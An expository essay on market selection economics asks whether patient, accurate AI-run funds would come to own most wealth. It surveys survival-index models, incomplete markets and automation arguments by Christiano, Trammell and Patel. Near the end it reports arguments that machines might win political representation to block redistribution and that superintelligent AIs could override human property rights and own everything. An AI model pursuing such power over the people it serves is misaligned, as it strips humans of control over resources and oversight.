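Volatility is the typical distance of a year's return from its average. Suppose stock returns have a volatility of 16 percentage points, and investors who own half the market overestimate the average return by 2 points. The growth gap is about 0.008 a year, so their share would take around 140 years to fall from a half to a quarter. The decline is slow because a 2-point error, though a serious mistake about the average return, is small compared with the good and bad luck of a single year.

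Trading more often on the same opinion does not help the accurate trader. Each day's trading involves a much smaller error and less volatility, and the gaps from 250 trading days add up to the same 0.008. The accurate trader gains faster by having more separate opinions. If the mistaken investors were equally wrong about 20 unrelated assets, the gap would be 20 times as large and their share would halve in about seven years.

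Selection is much faster in models with many assets. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) calibrate one in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*. In it, an irrational investor who gets expected returns wrong by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of his wealth in about 25 years. That is a growth gap of about 0.12 a year, nearly four times the gap between traders with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96. This model is a closer guide than Yan's to AI traders' prospects if they judge thousands of individual companies better than people do, but Yan's is closer if their advantage is only in judging the economy as a whole.

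Investors' preferences can also hold them back. In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang model investors who all have correct beliefs, but some are loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. These investors avoid stocks and so earn less. After 100 years they still have, on average, more than half of their initial share of wealth. Their influence on stock prices fades much faster than their share of wealth, because they stop buying stocks. Conversely, AI traders might set most prices long before they held most wealth.

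Small differences in saving can overturn these results. In one of Easley and Yang's calibrations, raising the loss-averse investor's patience by 2 per cent lets him dominate in the long run. They compare this with Yan's finding that a slight advantage in patience can let an investor dominate despite large and persistent errors. Both results make sense because an investor who loses no more than half his share in a century has a growth gap of roughly 0.01 a year at most, and a 2 per cent difference in patience changes growth by about 0.02 a year.

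Even an investor who knows that prices are wrong may be unable to bet heavily against them. Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2005), in *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?*, model a market in which other people's changing moods make prices swing too much. A rational investor in this market has to predict both whether and when prices will return to normal. Because that prediction may be wrong, the investor's best strategy includes long-term bonds as protection. They conclude that rational investors can do little to exploit the excess volatility "except in the very long run".

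### What patience means for an AI trader

An AI doesn't need to care about the future for these results to apply. Blume and Easley point out that preferences affect selection only through the behaviour they produce, so the analysis also applies to traders that follow fixed rules. In their model of such traders, the winner saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and divides its investments according to the true probabilities. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which compares different kinds of learning algorithm, likewise measures relative entropy from how an agent divides its money.

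An AI trader's patience is therefore set by the rule for how much its fund pays out, which the owner usually chooses. If the owner withdraws 4 per cent a year to live on, the fund is exactly as impatient as a household with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.96. How patient the AI model appears in tests matters only if somebody lets it decide the payouts.

Running costs also reduce a fund's effective patience. Suppose the fund pays its owners 1 per cent of its assets a year, spends another 1 per cent on computing and data, and pays its manager 1 per cent. Its effective discount factor is then 0.97, compared with 0.99 if it only paid its owners. Against rivals with a factor of 0.96, the growth gap falls from 0.031 to about 0.010, and the time to go from 1 per cent of the market to half rises from 149 years to about 443. Hedge funds have traditionally charged 2 per cent of assets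 a year plus 20 per cent of profits. At those rates, a fund earning 8 per cent before fees loses over 3 per cent of its assets a year to fees, even if its owners withdraw nothing.

Fees count as spending only when the money leaves the fund. A manager who reinvests the fees in the same fund owns more of it, but the AI controls as much wealth as before. But the AI's share of the market does fall when a client moves savings from an AI fund to a human manager, even though the client has consumed nothing.

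Unlike fees, computing costs need not grow in proportion to the fund. If an AI costs $5 million a year to run, that is 5 per cent of a $100 million fund but 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion one. Suppose the fund's other spending is 1 per cent of its wealth a year, its rivals spend 4 per cent of theirs, and it forecasts no better than they do. Its wealth then shrinks relative to theirs if it has less than about $167 million, and grows relative to theirs if it has more. In Lucas and Stokey's model, households become less patient as they get richer, which keeps wealth spread out. An AI fund with fixed running costs in effect becomes more patient as it grows, because those costs take a smaller share of its wealth.

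## Conditions under which the best trader does not take over

The theorem about survival indices assumes that traders can bet on every possible event and live forever, that no newcomers join them, and that their total resources never grow beyond a fixed limit. Economists have since dropped these assumptions one at a time. In some of the resulting models, better forecasts no longer give a trader an advantage, and in a few, the trader with worse forecasts ends up with all the wealth.

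### Bets that nobody can make

Accurate traders can fail to take over when some bets are unavailable, as Blume and Easley showed in 2006. Their later survey gives an example in which two investors can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every period. One investor knows this, but the other believes the asset triples his money. They are equally patient, and both value money by its square root, so they save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate investor saves 25 per cent of her wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5 per cent of his, so the optimist's share of their combined wealth grows.

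Both traders earn the same return on what they save, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to hers grows by 50 per cent each period. If they start with equal wealth, she has 40 per cent of their combined wealth after one period and less than 2 per cent after ten. In a complete market, she could have sold him claims that pay only if the asset triples, and his share would have shrunk toward zero instead.

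Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and a small change reverses it. With logarithmic utility, both investors would save the same fraction of their wealth and the mistake would make no difference. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the optimist would save about 18 per cent less than the accurate investor, because he would think he could save less and still be rich later. Incomplete markets stop accurate traders from profiting from other people's mistakes, so survival depends on saving, and mistakes are not an advantage in general. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found similarly that a patient trader with correct beliefs can be the one who vanishes in a market with only money and one risky asset.

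Some disagreements never lead to a trade. Suppose a share in an umbrella maker pays $2 if it rains, $1 if it is cloudy and nothing if it is sunny, and the only other asset is a savings account that pays no interest. One investor puts the chances of rain, cloud and sun at 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and another puts them at 10, 80 and 10. Both expect the share to pay $1 on average. If the share costs $1 and their incomes do not depend on the weather, neither wants to buy or sell it. An AI that knew the true chance of cloud would earn nothing from it until somebody created a claim that paid only on cloudy days.

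Coury and Sciubba (2009) prove in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that, for any trader who survives in an incomplete market, there are wrong beliefs that would have led to exactly the same trades. They also construct markets in which a trader who is both mistaken and impatient survives and affects prices. For example, she might want to spend her money now but save as much as a patient person would because she wrongly fears hard times. Coury and Sciubba choose her beliefs and discount factor to offset each other, so they prove that such survivors can exist but not that they are common.

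AI traders would therefore gain least from forecasts about things that few people can bet on, such as an individual's future wages or the price of one house. Their patience would still count, although households that save a lot because they are worried about their jobs could match a patient fund without being patient themselves. (Incomplete markets may also have benefits: Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, propose a way to rank market structures when traders disagree.)

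### Economies that grow

In the basic theorem, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives. They matter again if total resources grow without limit. For traders with constant relative risk aversion, the calculation in Blume and Easley's survey amounts to a new survival index:

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs − relative risk aversion × growth rate of the economy.

Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and everyone has correct beliefs. An AI trader with a discount factor of 0.99 and a relative risk aversion of 3 has an index of about −0.070. Households with a discount factor of 0.96 and a relative risk aversion of 1 have an index of about −0.061. Their index is higher, so the households come to own most of the wealth, although they are much less patient. If growth were below about 1.5 per cent, the AI trader would come to own most of it.

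Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen if growth were perfectly certain, so "risk aversion" is a misleading name for what matters here. People with a high value dislike uneven consumption, so in a growing economy, where they expect to be richer later, they spend more today.

A fund that pays out a fixed percentage of its assets follows the same payout rule as a trader with logarithmic utility, so growth tends to favour it over more cautious households. If the fund has a discount factor of 0.99, and households have a discount factor of 0.96 and a relative risk aversion of 3, the households' share eventually shrinks by about 1 per cent a year without growth and by about 2.4 per cent a year with 2 per cent growth.

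Human rivals could reduce this disadvantage if they care about keeping up with other people's consumption. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studies investors who judge their consumption against the general standard of living. If their relative risk aversion is above 1, the investor who cares most about keeping up survives, other things being equal, because that investor has a reason to save for a future in which everyone else will be richer. Muraviev also finds that a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it too much. An AI that finds real patterns in data but overestimates how informative they are could therefore lose to people who ignore the data.

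Growth also makes it harder to tell from prices who holds most of the wealth. Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed in 2006 that, when investors consume only at a final date, irrational traders can still have a large effect on prices after their share of wealth has become negligible. An AI could therefore own almost everything in such a market while other people's mistakes still affected prices.

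### Preferences that separate risk from timing

In the models so far, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike moving consumption from one year to another. Economists can separate the two by using recursive preferences. Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that under these preferences, even in a complete market, a trader with wrong beliefs can survive alongside an accurate one or dominate.

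Traders with wrong beliefs can survive by saving more, as with the optimist who expected his money to triple. A trader who wrongly thinks that prices are out of line expects to profit from them, so she saves more if she is willing to postpone consumption. If she also dislikes risk, she bets too little to lose much. With ordinary preferences she cannot combine these traits, because anyone so willing to postpone consumption also bets boldly. Optimists can also survive because they hold more shares and so collect more of the extra return that shares pay for their risk.

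The saving effect can be small. Suppose the chance of rain is 50 per cent and almost everyone knows it, but a trader with very little wealth believes it is 55 per cent. Her relative risk aversion is 5, and for each extra 1 per cent of return she expects, she plans to raise next year's consumption by 2 per cent relative to this year's. If she bets once a year, she loses about 0.02 per cent of her wealth a year but saves an extra 0.1 per cent, so her wealth grows by about 0.08 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. Many estimates suggest that households respond much less than this, and if she responded by less than 1 per cent, her share of wealth would shrink.

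### When people die and funds do not

Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, simulate a market in which a million people bet every week on a public signal, such as whether a newspaper columnist will write something optimistic. The chance of optimism equals the average opinion in the population, so it drifts as opinions change. People base their forecasts mostly on the past year. They live 50 years on average, and when one dies, a newcomer with a random opinion and no financial assets takes their place.

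Everyone in Bouchaud and Farmer's simulation receives the same income, yet wealth becomes very unequal. Because of debts, the person in the middle has wealth equal to only 39 per cent of the value of a person's future income, while one person in a thousand has about 50 times that value or more. The richest are people whose bold bets happened to succeed. Those with more accurate opinions die before they can benefit. The rich influence prices the most, so prices are sometimes wrong by more than 15 per cent.

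But nobody in this model is a better forecaster for long, because everyone learns in the same way. Suppose instead that one investor always knows the true probability, and that it is 51 per cent when everyone else thinks it is 50. Her growth gap is about 0.01 a year, so over 50 years her wealth rises by about 70 per cent relative to theirs. A fund with the same forecasts could keep trading after her death, and would go from 1 per cent of the market to half in about 440 years. If the others were wrong by five percentage points, it would take only 18 years. So a long life matters most to a trader with a small advantage, since one with a large advantage can get rich within a human lifetime.

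Mortality also makes people less patient. In the simulation, people have an annual discount factor of 0.97 and a roughly 2 per cent chance of dying each year, so they spend about 5 per cent of their wealth annually, compared with 3 per cent if they lived forever. The model exaggerates the difference between people and funds because nobody in it leaves anything to their children. Real families do, although the heirs may not inherit the skill or the thrift. An AI fund's owners also die, and their heirs may withdraw the money.

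New generations limit how much even a fund that lasts forever can own. Nobody can lend against the wages of people who have not been born, so each generation starts out owning its own future pay. A fund could in principle acquire all the world's shares, land and buildings, but it would still not own those future wages.

### Investors who hold or copy the market

An accurate AI can win almost nothing from investors who hold the whole market. Suppose a claim that pays $1 if it rains costs 55 cents, and a claim that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 45 cents. An investor who spends $55 on rain and $45 on dry owns 100 of each and collects $100 whether or not it rains. Other traders can win or lose money from each other without changing her share of the market. An index fund does the same with stocks by holding an equal fraction of every company.

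An AI's better forecasts therefore win money only from people who bet. If index holders own 40 per cent of the market and save as much as the AI does, the AI cannot get beyond 60 per cent, however good its forecasts are. In the earlier example, where all its rivals were betting, the AI needed 914 rounds to go from 1 per cent of the market to half. With these index holders, 914 rounds would take it from 1 per cent to half of the money that index holders don't own, which is 30 per cent of the market.

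In practice, holding an index fund only partly protects investors from better traders. The fund has to buy shares when a company joins the index, and better-informed traders can profit by selling to it. An investor who holds only shares is also betting that they will do better than bonds and property. Index funds give no protection against a more patient rival. If both earn the same return, but index holders spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year and the AI fund pays out 1 per cent, their wealth relative to the fund's halves in about 23 years.

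*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) analyses a trader who adopts the market's probabilities as its own beliefs. If everyone has logarithmic utility and is equally patient, this trader keeps a constant share of the market. Otherwise its share can change, because each of the other traders thinks the market is wrong and expects to profit from it. If they are all more cautious than logarithmic traders, this expectation makes them save less, and the market follower can end up with all the wealth. If they are all bolder, they save more, and the market follower's share can shrink to zero. Both results require the other traders to keep overtaking each other forever. If one of them permanently pulls ahead, as a superior AI would, the disagreement fades and the market follower survives.

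Copying the richest trader is much riskier. In an example from Massari, two traders take turns being right. A third trader copies whoever is ahead, or takes the average of the two when they are level. It always switches too late, and loses a quarter of its wealth relative to the others every two rounds, even though trading costs nothing. People who moved their savings to whichever AI fund had recently done best could lose money this way. If the same AI always did best, copying it would be safe.

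A less accurate trader also loses wealth more slowly if he gives some weight to the market price. Suppose an AI has become rich enough to bring the price of the rain claim to the correct 50 cents, while a rival still believes that the chance of rain is 55 per cent. If the rival gives his own estimate a weight of 10 per cent and the market price a weight of 90 per cent, he bets as if the chance were 50.5 per cent. His error is then a tenth as large, and he loses wealth about a hundredth as fast.

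*The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) shows that when some investors are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, both groups survive if they give enough weight to the probabilities implied by market prices. Those probabilities then become more accurate than any individual's own opinion. So an AI might forecast better than every human investor and still fail to drive them out, because it would also have to forecast better than their combined opinion.

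### How traders learn

An AI's accuracy depends on what it knows at first and on how it learns. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* compares two ways of learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and uses Bayes' rule to shift its money towards those that have predicted best. A no-regret learner adjusts its investments so that, on average, it eventually does about as well as the best fixed portfolio it could have chosen in hindsight, and it does not need a list of models to do this. Its *regret* is the total shortfall in its logarithmic wealth relative to that portfolio.

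If two traders start with equal wealth, the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth at any later date equals the difference between their regrets. A Bayesian learner's expected regret stays below a fixed limit if the correct model is among those it considers, so it drives out any rival whose regret keeps growing, however slowly. If the correct model is missing, the Bayesian learner's regret grows in proportion to time, and every no-regret learner eventually drives it out. Random errors in updating, even tiny ones that average zero, can also stop a Bayesian learner from settling on the correct model.

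But a nearly correct Bayesian can stay ahead for a long time. If its best model is wrong by five percentage points and its rival's regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, the Bayesian can expect to hold more wealth than its rival for about 40,000 rounds. At one round per trading day, that is about 160 years. The paper also simulates a market in which the true probability is 70 per cent and the Bayesian's closest model gives 80. The Bayesian had more than half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but over a million rounds it lost nearly everything.

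A change in the world can be worse for a Bayesian than a small permanent error. The learner may have almost ruled out the model that the change makes correct, and may take a long time to return to it. An AI that has learned from decades of low inflation could have this problem if inflation rises. The paper's remedy is to stop the weight on any model from falling too close to zero. This keeps regret below a fixed limit with high probability in a stable world, and lets the learner recover quickly after a change. AI traders that learn this way would keep more of their advantage, but so would human investors who did the same.

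### Rival strategies and market power

Many professional investors weigh a portfolio's average return against its variance, which measures how widely the return fluctuates. In *Selection in incomplete markets and the CAPM portfolio rule*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2020) model such an investor trading against one who uses the generalised Kelly rule. The market has one safe asset and one risky one, and both investors know the true probabilities. The Kelly investor either takes over or ends up with a constant, positive share of the market.

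Suppose the safe asset pays $1 and the risky one pays $0, $2 or $4 with equal probability. If the other investor's risk-aversion parameter is 1, a Kelly investor who starts with 1 per cent of the wealth gets to about 61 per cent and stops there. The gains stop because the other investor decides how many risky shares to hold without regard to her wealth. As she becomes poorer, those shares make up a growing fraction of her portfolio. Eventually she divides her money exactly as the Kelly investor does, so neither can gain on the other. If her risk-aversion parameter is below about 0.39, the two portfolios never match and the Kelly investor takes over.

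A very large AI fund can also try to move prices in its favour. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* models a trader big enough to do this in a complete market. If she is as patient as everyone else but forecasts less accurately, she still vanishes from the market. She uses her power to sell, at a good price, claims on events that she thinks will not happen, so she has no claim to a payout when they do.

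Size slightly weakens an accurate trader's advantage. In the rain market, an AI that knows the true chance is 50 per cent lowers the price of the rain claim when it bets against rivals who believe the chance is 55 per cent. To maximise its own growth in each round, it should allow for this effect and bet somewhat less against them. With half the market's wealth, it should bet as if the chance of rain were about 51.7 per cent. Even when it owns nearly everything, it should move no more than halfway towards its rivals' belief. Betting this way reduces its lead in growth rate over its rivals by at most a quarter, so it still takes over.

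### Noise traders as a group

De Long and his colleagues argued in 1991 that noise traders can survive as a group. Most of them take too much risk and eventually lose their share of the market, but a lucky few get rich so quickly that the group's share of wealth rises.

Blume and Easley reply that this works only with an infinite number of noise traders. Suppose a million people play the triple-or-nothing coin game described earlier, each with a separate coin. The group's total wealth grows on average by 50 per cent a round, but after about 20 rounds probably only one or two players have any money left, and soon afterwards none do. In any finite group of noise traders, each trader's share of wealth tends to zero, so the group's share does too.

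Their reply is correct about the long run, but a large group of people can postpone that outcome for a long time. Consider 100 million people who make separate bets like those of Kelly's gambler, but stake 20 per cent of their wealth each time. A typical person's wealth hardly changes, but the group's total wealth grows by about 2 per cent a bet for more than 900 bets, because a few people have extraordinary luck. A single Kelly bettor's wealth typically grows by 0.5 per cent a bet. This works only if the members' bets are unrelated and outsiders keep paying the winnings. Human investors tend to buy the same popular shares at the same time, so they would benefit much less from this kind of luck.

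The table summarises how each condition changes an AI trader's two advantages over human investors.

| Condition | Effect on the accuracy advantage | Effect on the patience advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Some bets are unavailable | Smaller, and zero where nobody can bet | Remains, but optimistic or worried rivals may save as much |
| The economy keeps growing | Differences in risk aversion can outweigh it | Differences in risk aversion can outweigh it |
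| Preferences separate risk from timing | Mistaken rivals can survive or dominate | Rivals' extra saving can offset it |
| People die but the fund does not | Larger, especially if the yearly gain is small | Larger, but newcomers still own their future wages |
| Rivals hold the whole market | Almost none against them | Unchanged |
| Rivals give weight to market prices | Much smaller, and sometimes reversed | Unchanged |
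| The AI's models are wrong or out of date | Shrinks and may reverse | Unchanged |
| Rivals weigh return against variance | Good bet sizing may win only part of the market | Not modelled |
| The AI is large enough to move prices | Up to a quarter slower in the rain market | Not modelled |
| Many rivals take separate, excessive risks | Delayed, but wins in the end | Unchanged |

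## The argument that full automation would strengthen the effect

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a simple model in which whoever controls resources this year also controls what those resources produce next year. Owners who consume part of their resources fall behind those who reinvest everything. Eventually the most patient owners control nearly all resources, and their shares stop changing. Christiano argues that this hasn't already happened in the world economy mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation.

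Christiano calls this model "empirically untenable" and gives four reasons. Parents influence their children's values only loosely, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of this generation cannot count on making up 1 per cent of the next. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of the world's output, because most output goes to wages. Governments would probably tax or confiscate much of that income. Owners also die and leave their money to managers whose aims differ slightly from theirs.

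Wages limit an investor's influence over the world more than they limit its share of capital. Suppose the world invests a quarter of its output each year, and an investor who owns 1 per cent of all capital earns 0.3 per cent of world output. If it reinvests all of that income, it accounts for 1.2 per cent of all investment, so its share of capital still rises.

Christiano argues that machines able to replace human workers would reverse all four conditions. Owners could choose their machines' values. Someone with 1 per cent of the machines would also collect 1 per cent of what used to be wages. A machine could manage a fortune indefinitely without its aims drifting. His answer on taxes, the most speculative of the four, is that machines that argue as persuasively as people might win political representation and oppose redistribution. He found the argument plausible but "very far from certain".

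### When workers stop being a bottleneck

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument, centred on wages, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* in December 2025. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have always needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich build more machines, the return on each machine falls and wages rise.

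The strength of this check depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when their relative cost changes. The table shows a textbook economy before and after the owners of capital double the number of machines. Before the doubling, the economy pays $30 to the owners and $70 to workers.

| Case | Income from capital | Wages | Capital's share of income |
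|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | $30 | $70 | 30% |
| After, if firms switch reluctantly (elasticity 0.5) | $21 | $97 | 18% |
| After, if firms switch readily (elasticity 2) | $48 | $79 | 38% |
| After, if machines and workers are interchangeable | $60 | $70 | 46% |

When firms do not readily replace workers with machines, owners who all try to get richer end up with less income than before. Trammell and Patel believe that real economies have worked roughly this way. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But if machines and workers are interchangeable, the income from each machine stays the same however many there are, and capital's share of total income is above 99 per cent after the number of machines has doubled ten times.

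In *capital-driven growth*, machines can produce more machines without running short of workers. Some jobs can remain. Trammell and Patel count an economy as fully automated if capital is abundant and machines can make every product, or something people accept as a close substitute.

Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They estimate that if everybody saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved at a higher rate or earned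 higher returns, income inequality would keep rising.

In Becker's model, capital ends up with the most patient people even without full automation. But everyone else in the model still has wages to live on, and automation would take away most of that income. A family that had spent its fortune could no longer rebuild it by working. New entrepreneurs now reduce old fortunes' share of total wealth, but under full automation those entrepreneurs would be machines that belonged to existing owners.

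Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to people who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly criterion, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Family trusts already let people leave money to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly. AI managers might make such commitments easier to keep.

### If everyone can buy the same advice

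If every owner used AI to invest, AI traders would manage all wealth, but none would gain an advantage over the others by being an AI. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for investment advice would get equally good advice. All traders would then have about the same relative entropy in the survival index, and only their discount factors would differ. So as AI forecasts improve, forecasting may have less effect on who gets rich, provided that everyone can buy them. They allow that an established trading firm could get more out of the same AI during a transition because of what it already knows, but they expect this knowledge to go out of date.

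Owners with the same AI could still have different luck. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whoever invests first and gets lucky early would end up with an enormous share. Suppose a thousand owners with $1 each put everything into separate projects, each with a one in ten chance of paying $20 and otherwise worth nothing. About a hundred owners get $20, ten times their previous share of the total, and the rest lose everything. An owner who spread the dollar over all the projects would have about $2, the same share as before. Early luck could therefore create large fortunes without harming owners who diversify. A more patient owner whose wealth grew 3 percentage points a year faster than a lucky owner's would need about 77 years to make up a tenfold difference.

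Equal advice also does not guarantee equal returns. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They attribute the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value. Only large investors can pay to investigate such assets. Rich investors can also afford more advice, the cost of which may grow more slowly than the sum they invest.

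Access to better investments can outweigh patience. Suppose a small investor earns 5 per cent and spends 1 per cent of her wealth a year, while a large one spends 4 per cent. If the large investor earns 7 per cent, her wealth still grows 1 point a year faster than his. If he earns 9 per cent, his grows 1 point faster than hers. A patient AI fund with 1 per cent of all wealth would be big enough to invest wherever it liked, but a patient household would not.

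Trammell has since become more optimistic about small investors. In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, he estimated that private companies make up well under 20 per cent of the market value of all but tiny companies. He added that AI could make it cheaper for firms to meet the disclosure rules for going public. He expects owning a slice of the whole economy to keep getting easier, as it has for decades. If so, large investors would lose much of this advantage, and saving would matter more.

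### Whether high returns speed up the process

Suppose nobody earns wages, returns compound continuously, and one owner saves 90 per cent of her investment income while everyone else saves 50 per cent. At a 5 per cent return, her wealth grows by 4.5 per cent a year and theirs by 2.5 per cent. With that gap of 2 points, her share of all wealth takes about 230 years to rise from 1 per cent to half. At a 50 per cent return, her wealth grows by 45 per cent a year and theirs by 25 per cent. The gap is then 20 points, and the same rise takes about 23 years.

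This acceleration depends on people saving a fixed fraction of their income. It disappears if they instead spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, as investors with logarithmic utility do. Suppose the patient owner spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year and everyone else spends 4 per cent. At a 5 per cent return, her wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and theirs by 1 per cent. At a 50 per cent return, the growth rates are 49 and 46 per cent. The gap is 3 percentage points in both cases because a higher return raises both growth rates by the same amount.

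| Return | Saving 90% or 50% of income: years from 1% to half | Spending 1% or 4% of wealth: years from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 230 | about 150 |
| 20% | 57 | about 150 |
| 50% | 23 | about 150 |

Someone who spends 4 per cent of her wealth a year saves 20 per cent of her income at a 5 per cent return, but 92 per cent at a 50 per cent return. High returns thus make even impatient people save most of their income. Trammell and Patel's argument works whether people spend a fixed share of their wealth or save a fixed share of their income, since some still save more than others. But higher returns make wealth concentrate faster only if people save a fixed share of their income.

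Returns also matter if people differ in how willing they are to postpone consumption. When nobody earns wages and the return is certain, the wealth of a household with constant relative risk aversion grows by

(return − impatience) ÷ relative risk aversion.

Two groups of households might both discount the future by 1 per cent a year but differ in relative risk aversion, with one group at 1 and the other at 3. At a 5 per cent return, their growth rates differ by about 2.7 percentage points, and at 50 per cent by nearly 33. The households with a risk aversion of 3 save less because the value they place on extra consumption falls faster as they get richer.

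Trammell made a similar point in his conversation with Patel. He argued that someone who always wants more of what machines can provide, for instance to explore the universe, has more reason to save than someone who soon has enough, and so ends up with most of the wealth. The economist Alex Imas replied that most people's wants are not like that, and that rich people have usually spent their money, for instance on libraries. But he accepted that a few exceptions might be enough to produce this outcome.

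### A race to save before automation arrives

If wealth at the time of automation matters so much, people who expect automation have a reason to save beforehand. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what would happen if everyone did. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on an uncertain date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but households receive AI labour according to their wealth on that date. In the main case, a household 10 per cent richer than the others permanently receives 10 per cent more AI labour.

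Maresca takes the likely arrival dates from forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The one-year interest rate starts at 9.85 per cent with Cotra's dates and 16.34 per cent with Metaculus's. If wealth did not affect who gets AI labour, the rate would start at about 3 per cent in both cases.

Interest rates rise because owning capital now brings both its ordinary return and a claim on future AI labour. If households could still borrow at 3 per cent, they would all borrow to buy more capital. The households are identical, so none would want to lend, and the interest rate rises until nobody wants to borrow. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because so much saving makes capital abundant.

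Households in this model start out saving about 80 per cent of the economy's output. Since they all do it, each receives the same share of AI labour as if none had saved extra. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because all would be better off if they could agree to save less.

Nobody gains in the model because all its households are alike. If some were more patient, they would save more before the date and keep a larger share of AI labour afterwards. Maresca also considers cases in which AI labour depends more strongly on wealth, including one in which a household twice as rich as another would get four times as much AI labour. The model probably exaggerates the race, though, because its supply of AI labour never grows. In Trammell and Patel's world, people who missed the start could still invest in new machines, although they would begin further behind. Maresca calls the predicted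 saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less.

### Whether returns would stay high enough

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 per cent. Unless workers become completely worthless, that would require capital to keep accumulating faster than labour forever. People build another machine only if it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If the return drops below that level, accumulation stops.

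Fast progress raises the return a machine must earn, because new machines make old ones obsolete. The economist Brian Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year. If savers also want 3 per cent for waiting, a machine has to earn 33 per cent a year before depreciation. If machines produced 40 per cent of their value each year and lost 30 per cent, owners would need to reinvest three quarters of all output to keep the stock from shrinking. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies the related question of whether saving by the automated part of the economy can pay for its own continued growth.

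The 33 per cent bar would apply only while progress stayed this fast. If machines stopped improving and merely wore out at the 5 per cent a year that Albrecht suggests, the bar would fall to 8 per cent. Shortages of land or energy could still bring returns down. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn no more than about 5 per cent of income today and expect that share to stay low for a long time, though it might eventually approach 100 per cent. But such a shortage would not help people without property the way a shortage of workers does by raising wages. The gains from scarce land go to landowners, and patient investors can buy land.

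Even if Albrecht is right, the patient could still end up with most of the capital. He thinks accumulation might stop with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 per cent, and Becker's model shows that the most patient household can own all the capital in an economy that has stopped accumulating. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also describes an economy without endless accumulation, where wealth becomes concentrated because some people persistently earn higher returns than others. So Albrecht's objection weakens the claim that nearly all income would go to a few owners more than it weakens the claim that they would hold most wealth.

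Wages might also survive because customers want a person to do the work. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell questions the assumption of full automation that he and Patel had made. Part of the point of a concert is that people perform it, even if robots could play just as well. Imas described an experiment to Patel in which people paid much more for a one-off art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply.

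How much this would protect wages depends on who holds the money. If people who love concerts spend their wealth and people who want more machines reinvest theirs, spending will shift towards machines. Market selection could then lower labour's share of income even if most people's tastes did not change.

### Whether people would keep their capital

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but thinks the assumptions are absurd. His *Dos Capital* points out that they require people to survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions in a world of machines far cleverer than they are. Courts and governments would also have to keep respecting people's property, however much they owned. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting human property rights against superintelligent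 machines to waving an index card at the sea.

If property rights did collapse, we could no longer use the theorems about saving and trading to predict who ends up with what. Mowshowitz sees a dilemma even if property rights held. AIs that could legally own property would earn the best returns and come to own everything, but AIs that couldn't would find it hard to do business. The second half looks weaker, because AI-run hedge funds already trade with their clients' money and a company can hold assets on behalf of human shareholders.

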